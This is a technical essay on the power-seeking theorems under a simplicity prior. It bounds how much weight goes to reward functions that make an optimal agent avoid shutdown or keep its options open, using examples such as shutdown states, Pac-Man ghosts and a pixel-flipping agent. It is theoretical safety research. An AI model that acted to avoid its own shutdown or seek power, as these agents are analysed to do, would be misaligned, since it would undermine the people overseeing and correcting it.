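With a usable permutation φ, the odds against power-seeking are at most 2^k to 1, where k is the length of φ's description in bits plus a fixed overhead. In some environments k is small, in others it is thousands of bits, and some environments have no usable permutation.

We can describe a permutation by giving its position in a fixed-order list of all permutations of the same kind. *Analysis of Sorting Algorithms by Kolmogorov Complexity (A Survey)* (2009) states the general rule as a lemma that each element of a given finite set has complexity at most the logarithm of the set's size, plus a constant. The lemma is about plain Kolmogorov complexity, but it carries over to prefix complexity because all the position numbers can have the same length, so none is the beginning of another. As before, we don't count the bits needed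 to specify the number of states.

The names of the states have to stay fixed throughout. Otherwise we could make any involution simple by renumbering the states so that it swaps 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on. But that would also change which rewards are simple, and so change the prior.

### Swapping shutdown with one other state

Under average reward, one swap is enough to compare shutting down with everything else the agent could do. Let s′ be any other state that the agent can reach with certainty and then stay in. If shutdown is strictly best under R, then R(shutdown) > R(s′). Swapping the two states' rewards therefore makes staying in s′ strictly better than shutting down.

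Turner and colleagues get the same result as a corollary of theorem 6.13. They take shutdown as the smaller set of end points and all the agent's other end points as the larger one. The theorem also has a condition on end points in neither set, but here there are none. The rest of the environment can be as irregular as we like, because average reward does not depend on the route to an end point.

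Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives an example with eight states: a start, a shutdown state, and three states in each of two rooms. The agent values shutdown at 3, two states in the left room at 2, two in the right room at 1, and everything else at 0, so it shuts down. Swapping the values of shutdown and one of those right-room states makes the right room best. Eight states allow 28 swaps, so specifying one takes log₂ 28 bits, or about 4.8.

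With n states there are n(n − 1)/2 possible swaps. Describing one takes about as many bits as naming both states, minus one bit because their order doesn't matter. A swap takes 21 bits to describe with 2,048 states and 39 bits with a million. In the earlier example of a candy environment at the end of a 1,000-state maze, the swap of candy and chocolate takes about 19 bits, compared with the about 20,000 bits that a brute-force search needs to describe the maze.

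These figures are for a pair of states with no special names, and a shorter description is often possible. Any state where the agent can stay will do as s′, so we can pick the one with the shortest name. If shutdown is always the first state on the list and the agent can always stay in the last, "swap first and last" takes the same few bits however many states there are. For a family of environments that follow this convention, the bound doesn't weaken as the number of states grows.

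### Flipping one bit of an address

With discounting, the route matters too, so a usable permutation may have to move many states at once. That needn't make it expensive.

In one example environment, a hall has doors to a west wing and an east wing, each with 1,024 positions. The agent can't return to the hall after leaving it. Every position in the wings has an 11-bit address, in which the first bit gives the wing and the other ten give the place within it. The east wing has all the west wing's connections plus a few more. Flipping the first bit of every address, while leaving the hall fixed, turns each route through the west wing into a route of the same length through the east wing. Proposition 6.9 therefore applies at every discount rate, with going east as the option-preserving action.

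This permutation swaps 1,024 pairs of states, but we can describe it by saying which of the 11 bits to flip. That takes log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, plus the overhead. Describing a swap of a single arbitrary pair of the same 2,048 states takes 21 bits. The description length depends on how regular the permutation is and hardly at all on how many states it moves.

Turner and colleagues remark that environments in reinforcement learning tend to be regular in this way. In their example, a robot can move through three similar rooms, so its position can be given as a room number and a place within the room. They use this to argue that the end points in each room are copies of those in the others, as their theorem requires. The same regularity also keeps the description of a permutation short. There are three ways to choose which two rooms to exchange, so specifying the choice takes about 1.6 bits,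 however many places each room has.

### A matching with no pattern

Now suppose the simulator's builder numbered the east wing in random order. The two wings still have the same pattern of connections, but flipping a bit no longer maps one onto the other. If each wing is irregular enough, only one pairing of their positions preserves the connections, and we have to describe that pairing. There are 1,024! ways to pair the 1,024 positions in one wing with the 1,024 in the other, so the description takes up to log₂(1,024!) ≈ 8,769 bits.

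Almost no random numbering allows a much shorter description, because short programs are as scarce here as they were for reward functions. Fewer than about one matching in 1,000 can have its description shortened by more than ten bits.

| Permutation | Bits, before overhead | Worst odds against power-seeking, before overhead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange two of three similar rooms | 1.6 | 3 to 1 |
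| Flip one bit of an 11-bit address | 3.5 | 11 to 1 |
| Swap two of 8 states | 4.8 | 28 to 1 |
| Swap two of 2,048 states | 21 | about 2 million to 1 |
| Match two halves of 1,024 states in arbitrary order | 8,769 | about 10^2,640 to 1 |

The overhead covers the code that decodes the description and applies the permutation. If it is 30 bits, it multiplies all these odds by about a billion, and the bound for the bit flip is only that the odds are no worse than about 12 billion to 1. So for permutations with short descriptions, the overhead is most of the total length. It doesn't grow with the environment, though, a property that Turner originally claimed for every environment with a usable permutation.

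As with the maze, the last row gives no useful lower bound on the total weight of power-seeking rewards. The reward that assigns 1 to a single east-wing position and 0 to all others is power-seeking, and its weight alone is a far better lower bound than 2^−8,769.

Under average reward, the matching that takes many bits to describe can be unnecessary. If the agent can reach every position in its wing and stay there, only the positions matter, so any one-to-one matching of the wings works. This includes the bit flip, even when the east wing's numbering is scrambled.

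### Rewards built from a few features

Hardly anyone who designs a reward picks a separate number for each of a million states. Turner has made this criticism of the original theorems: a game-playing agent gets points for eating dots or scoring touchdowns, and most state permutations of such a reward are complicated functions that nobody would write down. A more realistic reward is a weighted sum of a few features,

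R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + w_m f_m(s)

where f₁(s) might be the number of keys the agent holds in state s, and w₁ the value of a key.

Let the features be fixed and known, and put the simplicity prior on the list of weights. We can then permute the weights instead of the states. Any permutation of m weights costs at most log₂(m!) bits plus a constant, which is 4.6 bits for four features and 21.8 for ten. Swapping just two of the ten weights costs 5.5 bits. The number of states doesn't come into it. (If the features aren't given, a program that starts from the full list of rewards has to work out the weights first, so it also needs a description of the features.)

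Turner gives an example in which counting features gives a stronger guarantee than counting states. An agent can go left, towards a triangle, or right, towards a circle and a star, and its reward depends only on the shape it is standing on. There are two possible places to end up on the left and three on the right, from which the theorems guarantee only that at least half of the permuted variants of a reward function favour going right. If we count shapes instead, with one on the left and two on the right, at least two thirds of the permuted variants favour going right for every choice of three weights, counting ties as agreement. Describing the swap of the triangle's and circle's weights takes 1.6 bits, because it is one of three possible pairs.

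*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and error and needn't be optimal. Its example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The agent's reward is a weighted count of the items it holds at the end. Suppose the weights are all positive and different, and the training algorithm can explore the first room, which contains a key, and three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If training produces an agent that stays in the first room, Turner and Tadepalli infer that the key must be worth more than the sword. Training with those two weights swapped then produces an agent that leaves to get the sword. There are six pairs of items, so the swap takes 2.6 bits to describe, even though the game has an enormous number of possible screens.

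A swap that is short to describe only helps if it changes what the algorithm does. Turner and Tadepalli point out that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room whatever the weights, so swapping them can't make it seek power.

Turner also warns that a symmetry between states may not correspond to any permutation of the features. In one example, the features are the agent's coordinates x and y. The left path leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), and the right path leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). The two paths are mirror images in terms of states. But with weights of −1 and −2, the reward is 3 at the left end and −3 at the right end, and swapping the weights changes neither reward, so the agent goes left either way. To avoid this problem, Turner requires that relabelling the states and then reading off their features give the same result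 as reading off the features and then permuting them.

In this example the simplicity prior is less restrictive than the count. Exchanging each state with its mirror image has the same effect as flipping the sign of both weights, which takes a fixed number of bits to describe. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* relies on the same fact. So if the prior covers both positive and negative weights, the total probability of weights that favour going left is at most a constant multiple of the total for weights that favour going right. If the designer uses only negative weights, the mirror-image reward isn't available. Turner and Tadepalli's definition therefore requires every permuted list of weights to stay within the allowed set.

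### Utility over histories of actions

A permutation can also have a short description in environments where the count doesn't favour power-seeking. Turner describes a deterministic environment in which an agent watches a 100 × 100 black-and-white image for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what it sees.

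Suppose first that utility depends on everything the agent observes. Dying leads to one possible history, while flipping the second pixel leaves 10,000^49 = 10^196 histories open. A typical one takes about 651 bits to specify, but the argument needs only one, and "flip the second pixel every time" describes one briefly. Swapping that history with the history of dying therefore also has a short description, which limits the odds against staying alive.

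If utility also depends on the agent's actions, a dead agent still chooses which pixel to "flip", and different choices count as different histories even though they all look the same to the agent. The two first moves then lead to 10^196 histories each. Swapping the two branches turns every utility function that strictly favours dying into one that strictly favours the second pixel, and vice versa. The count is therefore tied for every utility function, and Turner concludes that there is no general tendency to stay alive in this setting.

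If we name each history by its sequence of actions, the branch swap is easy to describe: on the first move, read "first pixel" as "second pixel" and the reverse. Because it works in both directions, it gives two bounds. With P for the weight of the utility functions that favour surviving, and N for the weight of those that favour dying,

2^−k × N ≤ P ≤ 2^k × N

If k were 5, surviving would have between 3% and 97% of the weight, ignoring ties. In the candy environment, the swap gives only the lower bound because it does not change the rewards that favour the hug.

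A reader asked Turner whether results like these would hold under a simplicity prior. Turner answered that they would change quantitatively but not qualitatively, because a function such as "1 if the agent takes this action at this step, and 0 otherwise" is about equally short for every action. That is plausible for an ordinary machine, but the bounds still allow the prior to favor either branch by a factor of up to 2^k.

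### Ghosts that move at random

All these description lengths assume that a usable permutation exists. Turner and colleagues apply their corollary to a Pac-Man position where going left means running into a ghost and reaching a single "game over" state, while other directions keep thousands of end points within reach. Swapping "game over" with one of those end points makes survival optimal.

A commenter objected that this depends on the ghosts being predictable. Suppose that at any time at least one ghost is moving at random, and that the state includes every ghost's position. Running into the ghost now still leads to one final screen with certainty, so the vector for that option has a 1 in one entry and 0 everywhere else. If Pac-Man survives this move, the ghosts' positions at the end of the game are unpredictable, so every vector for surviving spreads its probability over several screens.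 As in the earlier example with a 90% chance of chocolate, relabelling can't turn a certain outcome into an uncertain one, so no permutation is usable.

The commenter asked for an environment with randomness in every transition to which the theorems do apply. The two wings provide an example if their floors are slippery and each step in the west wing goes wrong with the same probabilities as the corresponding step in the east wing. Flipping the first bit of the address then matches the probabilities as well as the connections. Randomness causes trouble when it differs between the options, which is the irregular kind that Turner and colleagues warn about.

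Randomness can weaken the case for survival, although the lack of a usable permutation doesn't imply that most rewards favour dying. In an extreme case, the ghosts might make the final screen so unpredictable that Pac-Man has no influence over it. The expected reward for surviving would then be the average over many screens. If each screen's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, that average is close to 1/2, and the known "game over" screen has a higher reward about half the time.

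### Nearly exact symmetries

Turner and colleagues hope that future work will extend the theorems to sets of options that are "almost similar". Such an extension would have many uses. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) write in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* that real environments "almost never" have the full symmetry that learning algorithms in their field assume. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) makes a similar point about random environments, and groups states whose probabilities differ by at most a small amount ε.

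Small mismatches can add up. Chang and colleagues bound their effect on the value of the best policy by the largest one-step error divided by 1 − γ. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.99, and one action's transition probabilities are off by 1%, the bound is 198. This is almost uninformative, because no two values in such an environment can differ by more than 200.

A simplicity prior creates a further problem even when the mismatch stays small. Suppose that φ maps each option after the option-closing action close to some option after the option-preserving one, so that their rewards differ by at most δ whenever all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The five-step proof of the power-seeking theorems uses the exact match twice, so an approximate match weakens its bound by 2δ. φ·R is still power-seeking if the option-closing action wins by more than 2δ under R, but may not be if it wins by less.

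Suppose waiting is slightly unreliable in the candy environment under average reward. An agent that chooses chocolate or the hug gets it 99% of the time and otherwise ends up with an empty box forever, while an agent that chooses candy always gets it. If the rewards are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, the swap of candy and chocolate fails for only about one reward function in 400. In these cases, candy is best both before and after the swap because candy and chocolate are worth nearly the same.

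One of those exceptions is the reward function that assigns 1 to any treat and 0 to an empty box. Candy yields 1 and waiting yields 0.99, so candy is strictly better, and swapping candy with chocolate leaves the reward function unchanged. If treats were reliable, candy and waiting would tie. A slight flaw in the symmetry can therefore turn a very simple tie into a non-power-seeking reward that the permutation doesn't pair with any other. One such reward in 400 is negligible in a uniform count, but under a simplicity prior it could outweigh the other 399.

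At least one exception is fairly simple, however rare the exceptions are. A program that finds the first exception by brute-force search has length K(E) plus a constant, where E is again the description of the environment. If the prior supplies E to the program as input, the length is just a constant, so the exceptions' total weight stays above a fixed minimum even as they become rarer. *Average-Case Complexity* presents a related result by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, which says that if inputs have weight 2^−K(x), solving a problem well on average is as hard as solving it in the worst case. This is because an algorithm that does well enough on average can be wrong on only finitely many inputs.

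### Reversing the reward

When the option-closing action leaves exactly one outcome, as shutdown does, we can bound the total weight without a symmetry. Replacing R with 1 − R reverses the agent's preferences, so if shutdown is strictly better than every alternative under R, it is strictly worse than every alternative under 1 − R. Describing this replacement takes a fixed number of bits, and different reward functions have different reversals. The odds against power-seeking are therefore below a constant that doesn't depend on the environment.

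The argument that reverses rewards, replacing R with 1 − R, covers Pac-Man with random ghosts and the unreliable chocolate. For shutdown, it also restores the kind of constant that Turner had to withdraw. But 1 − R is usually not a permuted variant of R, so the argument gives no guarantee within an orbit. It also requires the prior to include the reversed rewards.

It also fails when the option-closing action leaves more than one outcome. Suppose the reward is 1 in one position of the west wing, 0 in the rest of that wing, and 1/2 throughout the east wing. An agent that maximizes average reward and can stay anywhere in its wing goes west. Reversing the reward swaps the 1 and the 0s in the west wing and leaves the east wing at 1/2, so the agent still goes west.

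## Weighing a whole orbit instead of one permutation

Many environments have more than one usable permutation. In the candy environment, we can swap candy with chocolate or candy with the hug, and a bound based on a single permutation leaves out one of these swaps. Turner expected that including all the permutations would make the bound much stronger. It does when every reward function counts equally, but it helps less under a simplicity prior, because specifying which of the many permutations to apply takes bits.

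### Counts with many permutations

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem 3.6 gives a stronger bound. Suppose that n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ each turn every non-power-seeking reward in an orbit into a power-seeking one, and that no two of them ever produce the same result, even from different starting rewards. Then each non-power-seeking reward has n power-seeking partners that it shares with no other, so power-seeking rewards outnumber the others in that orbit by at least n to 1. In the candy environment n = 2, which matches its table of four power-seeking rows and two non-power-seeking ones.

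The condition about different results is necessary. Turner and Tadepalli's appendix describes a contrived decision rule for three outcomes, which we can call candy, chocolate and hug. The agent takes candy if their rewards, in that order, are (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) or (3, 2, 1), and waits in the other three cases. Swapping candy with chocolate turns each candy case into a waiting case, and so does swapping candy with hug. But the six results include only three different waiting cases, each produced twice, so the agent takes candy in three cases and waits in three.

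Agents that maximise reward don't behave like this. For them, the theorem requires only that the larger set of options contains n copies of the smaller set, and that each permutation swaps the smaller set with one copy and leaves the other copies alone. If dying leads to two possible end points and surviving leads to 51, then 25 copies fit, with one end point left over. The theorem then guarantees that surviving is at least as good as dying in 25/26 of the orbit. Turner conjectured that the true figure is 51/53. That figure follows from symmetry if the agent can reach every end point with certainty and stay there, because the highest reward falls equally often on each of the 53 end points across the orbit.

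The same counts hold for agents that minimise reward, that choose higher-reward outcomes with higher probability, or that accept any outcome whose reward is above a threshold. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) builds on the theorem with results about trained agents.

The number n can be enormous. In Turner's environment with the 100 × 100 image, we can swap the history of dying with any of the 10^196 observation histories open to a surviving agent. For every utility function over observations, the variants that favour surviving therefore outnumber those that favour dying by at least 10^196 to 1. Even if flipping the first pixel limited the agent to two pixels instead of killing it, leaving 2^49 histories, the histories available after flipping the second pixel would contain more than 10^181 separate copies of that set.

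These numbers depend heavily on what goals can refer to. With four pixels instead of 10,000, the odds are 4^49 to 1, or about 3 × 10^29 to 1, for utility functions over whole histories. If the agent instead maximises average reward over states, only the final image matters, and the odds are 8 to 1. (Turner gives 16 to 1, but every move flips exactly one pixel, so only half of the 16 images have the right parity to come up at the end.)

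To illustrate 10^196, Turner said that two atoms picked at random from the whole universe are about 10^117 times more likely to be the same atom than a utility function is to favour dying. When a reader asked whether this assumed a uniform distribution over utility functions, Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors on the original theorems, agreed that the comparison makes sense only under that assumption. The theorems count permutations, but as Thorstad notes, the probability that an act is optimal depends on credences over reward functions.

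### Shah's argument and its retraction

The reader also asked whether the results would hold under a more realistic prior, such as a simplicity prior. Shah thought the numbers would change but the conclusion would probably be similar. Shah argued that for every reward function that doesn't lead to power-seeking, we could prove that N others do, each more complex than the original by at most a small constant number of bits.

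If this were true, the variants would keep most of their numerical advantage. With N = 10^196 and a constant of 100 bits, each variant would have about 10^−30 of the original's weight, and together the variants would outweigh the original by about 10^166 to 1.

Another commenter pointed out that a constant number of bits isn't enough to pick out one variant from N. If describing the permutation takes n bits, each variant's guaranteed weight falls by a factor of 2^n. The guaranteed weights of the N variants add up to more than the original's weight only if n is below log₂ N, but descriptions that short can't distinguish N permutations. In the pixel example, log₂ N is about 651 bits. Before overhead, each of the 10^196 variants is guaranteed about 2^−651 times the original's weight, so their total is about equal to the original's weight.

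Shah accepted this and changed the extra cost to a constant plus a term of order log N. The provable result would then put power-seeking slightly behind, though Shah did not expect the bound to be tight. (Shah had first described the extra bits as the number of times to apply the permutation. The commenter replied that the permutations in these theorems undo themselves, so repeating one gets nowhere. The extra bits have to say which usable permutation to take from a list.)

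The commenter then pointed out that the remaining constant depends on the environment. Shah had made the same error that Turner had to correct, and retracted the claim. In a later edit, Shah still thought similar results would likely hold in practice, but considered the case weaker than before and the effect probably smaller.

### Why the number of permutations cancels against their cost

The commenter's point about log₂ N doesn't depend on the environment or on how we list the permutations. Let φ₁, …, φₙ satisfy the conditions of theorem 3.6 in every orbit, and let P and N again be the total weights of the power-seeking and non-power-seeking rewards. Each partner φᵢ·R costs at most K(φᵢ) + c bits more than R, where c is the fixed overhead for applying a permutation. Adding up all the partners gives

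P ≥ Σᵢ 2^−(K(φᵢ) + c) × N = 2^−c × S × N, where S = Σᵢ 2^−K(φᵢ)

The n permutations are all different, so their shortest programs are different too, and by Kraft's inequality S is at most 1. This argument therefore can't establish a stronger bound than P ≥ 2^−c × N, however many permutations an environment has. Since c is a program length and can't be negative, the argument can't show that power-seeking rewards are more probable than the others.

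Adding permutations still helps, because the bound from a single swap of two arbitrary states gets worse as the number of states grows, while the sum over all such swaps with shutdown does not. Suppose that we can swap shutdown with any of 1,023 other states, that naming the other state takes 10 bits, and that the rest of the description is included in a 30-bit overhead. One swap guarantees P ≥ 2^−40 × N, which is about one part in a trillion. All 1,023 swaps together guarantee about 2^−30 × N, or one part in a billion. With a million other states, naming one takes 20 bits and a single swap guarantees only 2^−50 × N, but all the swaps together still guarantee about 2^−30 × N.

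Conditioning on a description of the environment doesn't raise the limit. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives Kraft's inequality for conditional complexity, under which the sum of 2^−K(y | x) over all y is at most 1 for any fixed x. If x is the description of the environment, the same cancellation occurs.

This limits only what the argument can prove. As with a single permutation, the actual weight of power-seeking rewards may be far greater.

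### Half of an orbit can be complex and still have weight

When Turner withdrew the claim of a constant independent of the environment, Turner suggested another way to recover something like it, but left the question open. At least half of the permutations of any non-power-seeking reward yield a power-seeking one, and surely these permutations can't all be complex.

As far as counting goes, a set containing half of all permutations can consist entirely of complex ones, with no pattern that would make them much shorter to describe. For 1,024 states, there are 1,024! permutations, slightly more than 2^8,769. Fewer than 2^8,768 programs are shorter than 8,768 bits, so more than half of the permutations take at least 8,768 bits to describe.

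But there are about 2^8,768 of them, so if each has a weight of around 2^−8,769, their total weight is substantial. The cancellation that defeated Shah's argument helps here, because their number makes up for their high complexity. We can use this without permutations by weighing the members of the orbit directly. The resulting bound doesn't seem to appear in the power-seeking literature, but it follows from textbook facts in a few lines.

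Let O be the orbit of a reward function R, and |O| the number of members. The members are all the different arrangements of R's values, so a program that can print R can also print the whole orbit without any information about the environment. Let K(O) be the length of the shortest program that prints the members in a fixed order, and W(O) their total weight.

1. To specify a member R′, give a program for O and then the position of R′ in the list. So K(R′) ≤ K(O) + log₂|O| + c₁, where c₁ covers the code that reads the position and any rounding.
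2. A fraction f of the orbit has f × |O| members, each with weight at least 2^−(K(O) + log₂|O| + c₁). The size of the orbit cancels, so together they have weight at least f × 2^−c₁ × 2^−K(O).
3. Now feed the universal machine with coin flips. The probability that it prints some member of O is at least W(O). Add code that takes whatever reward function comes out and prints its whole orbit. The result is a machine that prints O with probability at least W(O). By the coding theorem, O then has a program of about −log₂ W(O) bits, so W(O) ≤ 2^c₂ × 2^−K(O) for some constant c₂.
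4. Combining steps 2 and 3, and writing c′ for c₁ + c₂:

weight of any fraction f of O ≥ f × 2^−c′ × W(O)

The first step also follows from a theorem in Grünwald and Vitányi. For every computable probability distribution P, the weight 2^−K(x) is at least P(x) / 2^(K(P) + c), where K(P) is the complexity of P and c is a constant. The uniform distribution over O gives each member probability 1/|O|, and its complexity is K(O) up to a constant.

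The closest published result concerns binary strings grouped by length. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* shows that the total weight of all strings of length n is at most a constant times the weight of the number n, so the fraction of these strings with complexity more than k bits below n is at most a constant times 2^−k. The same pattern holds for orbits. In step 1, K(O) + log₂|O| + c₁ is an upper bound on the complexity of every member, and the fraction of members k or more bits below this bound is at most a constant times 2^−k.

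The four steps don't use transitions, policies or the agent, and the environment affects them only through the count f. No program has to find a usable permutation or work out which members are power-seeking, so the argument avoids the error in the brute-force search. The constant c′ depends only on the universal machine. To answer Turner's question, the members of an orbit's power-seeking half may all be complex, but together they always have at least 2^−(c′ + 1) of the orbit's weight.

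The improvement is greatest where usable permutations are hard to describe. For the two wings whose numberings don't match, the bound from the permutation allowed odds of about 10^2,640 to 1 against power-seeking. In an orbit with no ties in the same environment, at least half of the members are power-seeking, so the odds against it are at most 2^(c′ + 1) to 1. If c′ were 200 bits, that would be about 10^60 to 1. This is still a very weak guarantee, but it would be the same for wings with a million positions.

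The bound holds for any property that a fraction f of the orbit has. It therefore also covers Turner and Tadepalli's other decision-makers, including agents that minimise reward. (The no-free-lunch theorems of optimisation theory rest on a similar count over permuted functions.)

Beyond a certain point, though, more lopsided counts barely increase the weight this bound guarantees. If there are no ties, odds of 8 to 1 mean that f = 8/9, and odds of 10^196 to 1 mean that f is almost exactly 1. The guaranteed weight is only one eighth larger in the second case.

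### Large constants and many ties

The constant c′ may be large. For the coding theorem, *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* constructs a special-purpose machine on which an object printed with probability p has a program at most four bits longer than −log₂ p. The universal machine needs a description of that machine to imitate it, so c′ includes the length of this description as well as the length of the code for handling orbits.

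A machine can be designed to make c′ large. The rigged machine described earlier requires 20 ones before any program except the one for the candy reward. In the candy reward's orbit, f is 2/5 and the two power-seeking members have at most 2^−19 times the candy reward's weight, so c′ is at least 17 bits on this machine.

Ties are a separate problem, because an n-to-1 count leaves them out, while f is a fraction of the whole orbit. Turner and Tadepalli describe an agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3. Suppose that death and two ways of surviving are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. In the two arrangements where death is worth 0, the agent always survives. In the other four, death and one way of surviving are both worth at least 3, and the agent is equally likely to choose either. These four are ties, so f is only 1/3, even though no arrangement favours death.

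In large environments f can be much smaller. Suppose the candy environment is at the end of a maze, with about 1,000 states in total, and consider the reward functions that assign 1 to one state and 0 to the rest. Under average reward, one of these favours candy, two favour waiting, and the others are ties, so f is about 1/500, which weakens the bound by another 9 bits. If a reward function gives every state a different value, there are no ties and f is 2/3. But simple reward functions often have only a few distinct values, so ties tend to be common in the orbits to which the prior gives the most weight.

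A better proof wouldn't remove this problem, because no constant independent of the environment can cover every orbit. Suppose an environment has 1,024 states but the agent can stay in only two of them, shutdown and one other. The machine names shutdown with one bit and every other state with 11 bits, and we again reward one state at a time. The reward for shutdown then has 1,024 times the weight of the only power-seeking reward. This ratio grows with the number of states, and is about a million when there are about a million states and the other names have 21 bits.

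We can avoid the problem if the prior takes the environment's description E as given. A program can then use E to list only the power-seeking members of the orbit. Specifying one of them takes at most K(O | E) bits, plus the logarithm of the list's length, plus a constant. When we add up their weights, the length of the list cancels and f drops out. Power-seeking members therefore get at least a fixed share of the weight of any orbit that contains them. The same argument guarantees a fixed share for the non-power-seeking members and for the ties, if the orbit has any, so it doesn't favour power-seeking.

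### One shutdown state and 1,023 others

Suppose now that an agent can go to any of 1,024 states and stay there. One of them is shutdown, and the agent maximises average reward. How an orbit divides depends on how many states share the highest value:

| Reward function | Non-power-seeking | Ties | Power-seeking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A different value in every state | 1 in 1,024 | none | 1,023 in 1,024 |
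| 1 in one state, 0 elsewhere | 1 in 1,024 | none | 1,023 in 1,024 |
| 1 in half of the states, 0 elsewhere | none | half | half |
| 0 in one state, 1 elsewhere | none | 1,023 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
| The same value everywhere | none | all | none |

Shutdown can be strictly best only if exactly one state has the highest value. Such an orbit has no ties for best, because either shutdown or some other state has that value. So every orbit with a non-power-seeking member has f = 1,023/1,024, and the odds against power-seeking within it are at most slightly over 2^c′ to 1. This bound holds however many states we add and, unlike the argument that reverses rewards, it applies inside each orbit.

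The actual odds depend on how the machine names states. Take the orbit in which one state has reward 1 and the rest have 0. Suppose that the programs for these 1,024 reward functions differ only in the name of the rewarded state, so that everything else in them affects all the weights equally. The count is 1,023 to 1 in favour of power-seeking. Here are the odds by weight for four naming schemes:

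| Bits to name shutdown | Bits to name each other state | Odds for power-seeking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 to 1 |
| 6 | 11 | 32 to 1 |
| 1 | 11 | about 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 21 | about 1 to 1,025 |

With equal names, all the rewards have the same weight, and the count carries over exactly.

In the third row, shutdown is named 0, and every other state's name is a 1 followed by ten more bits. Shutdown's reward then has a relative weight of 2^−1, or 0.5. The other 1,023 rewards have a total weight of 1,023 × 2^−11, or 0.4995. Power-seeking rewards make up more than 99.9% of the orbit but have slightly less than half its weight.

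So the majority claim doesn't follow from a count, however lopsided. Adding states doesn't help. With a million other states and 21-bit names, the count is about a million to 1, but the names are ten bits longer, so the odds by weight are still about even. A bound from a single swap would become a thousand times weaker, because it compares shutdown's reward with only one of the others.

The last row requires a machine that uses most of its short programs for something else. Each of the 1,023 states can be named in about 10 bits, plus one bit to distinguish it from shutdown, so 21-bit names are about 10 bits longer than necessary. A machine can use names this long, but c′ limits the excess length.

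In the pixel example, let utility be 1 for one history of observations and 0 for all others. Suppose that one bit specifies the history of dying, and that each history after flipping the second pixel takes one bit plus a 652-bit position in a list. Surviving histories then outnumber the history of dying by 10^196 to 1, but their total weight is only about half as large.

### How much of a head start a count can absorb

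These examples suggest a condition under which power-seeking rewards stay ahead. Suppose that theorem 3.6 holds with n permutations, and that the n power-seeking partners of each non-power-seeking reward R are at most h bits more complex than R. Each partner then has at least 2^−h times the weight of R, so

P ≥ n × 2^−h × N

Power-seeking rewards therefore outweigh non-power-seeking ones whenever the head start h is less than log₂ n bits. This limit is just under 10 bits with 1,023 swaps and 651 bits in the pixel example.

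This is consistent with the commenter's objection to Shah. If we bound h only by the number of bits needed to describe a permutation, the bound uses up the whole allowance of log₂ n bits. But h is how much more complex the partners actually are, which can be much less. When every state has a 10-bit name, describing a swap of shutdown with another state takes about 10 bits, but h is zero because describing R already required a 10-bit name.

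Step 1 of the whole-orbit bound helps to identify the rewards that could cause trouble. No member of an orbit is above the ceiling of K(O) + log₂|O| + c₁ bits. If R is within k bits of this ceiling, no partner can be more than k bits more complex than R, so h is at most k. Only non-power-seeking rewards that are unusually simple for their orbit can overturn the count. They must be rare, but a simplicity prior gives rare simple members extra weight. If the non-power-seeking rewards have no head start in brevity, the count carries over and power-seeking rewards outweigh them by at least n to 1. (The majority claim also requires that ties don't have too much of the weight.)

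Shutdown could plausibly have such a head start. An environment may have one off state and a vast number of running states, which is why the count favours staying on. The same imbalance means that "off" identifies a state completely, while specifying one running state takes about log₂ n bits beyond "on".

Some of the running states may have short names too. Suppose that the names of shutdown and the last state on the list take two bits each, and the names of the other 1,022 states take 11 bits each. If we reward one state at a time, shutdown has a relative weight of 0.25, the last state has 0.25, and the rest have 0.499 in total. Power-seeking rewards then outweigh the rewards that favor shutdown by about 3 to 1. The argument that limits the odds against power-seeking doesn't show whether a real environment is closer to this case or to the one where only shutdown has a short name.

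## How no-free-lunch theorems fare under the same prior

Like the power-seeking theorems, the no-free-lunch theorems for search and optimisation give every permuted variant of a function equal weight. Several papers show what happens to the no-free-lunch theorems under a simplicity prior.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible functions, so an algorithm that does better than average on some functions does correspondingly worse on others. Each algorithm searches for a high value of an unknown function f, which assigns one of finitely many values to each of finitely many inputs. The algorithm reads the value at one input at a time, choosing each new input based on everything it has read so far and never repeating one. Any measure of its performance can depend only on the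 sequence of values it reads, such as the number of evaluations it needs to find the highest value.

### Three inputs and two values

There are eight functions from three inputs to the values 0 and 1. The string 100 denotes the function that is 1 at the first input and 0 at the other two. Permuting the inputs divides the functions into four orbits: {000}, {100, 010, 001}, {110, 101, 011} and {111}.

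We can now compare an algorithm that checks inputs 1, 2 and 3 in that order with an adaptive one. The adaptive algorithm starts at input 3, then checks 1 and then 2 if the value there was 0, or 2 and then 1 if it was 1.

| Function | Values read in fixed order | Values read by the adaptive algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 010 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 001 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
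| 110 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 101 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 011 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

Within each orbit, both algorithms read the same sequences of values, but on different functions. On average, they need two evaluations to find the 1 in the first orbit and 4/3 to find a 1 in the second.

A cleverer algorithm wouldn't help. Suppose an algorithm reads the same full sequence of values on two functions. It starts at the same input both times and reads the same value, so it goes to the same second input, and so on until the end. The two functions therefore agree everywhere, so different functions always produce different sequences. An orbit has exactly one function for each arrangement of its values, so every algorithm reads each arrangement exactly once across the orbit.

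A set of functions is *closed under permutation* if it contains every permuted variant of each of its members, so it is a union of whole orbits. The set {100, 010} isn't closed, because 001 is missing. On this set, the fixed order takes 1.5 evaluations on average and the adaptive algorithm takes 2.5.
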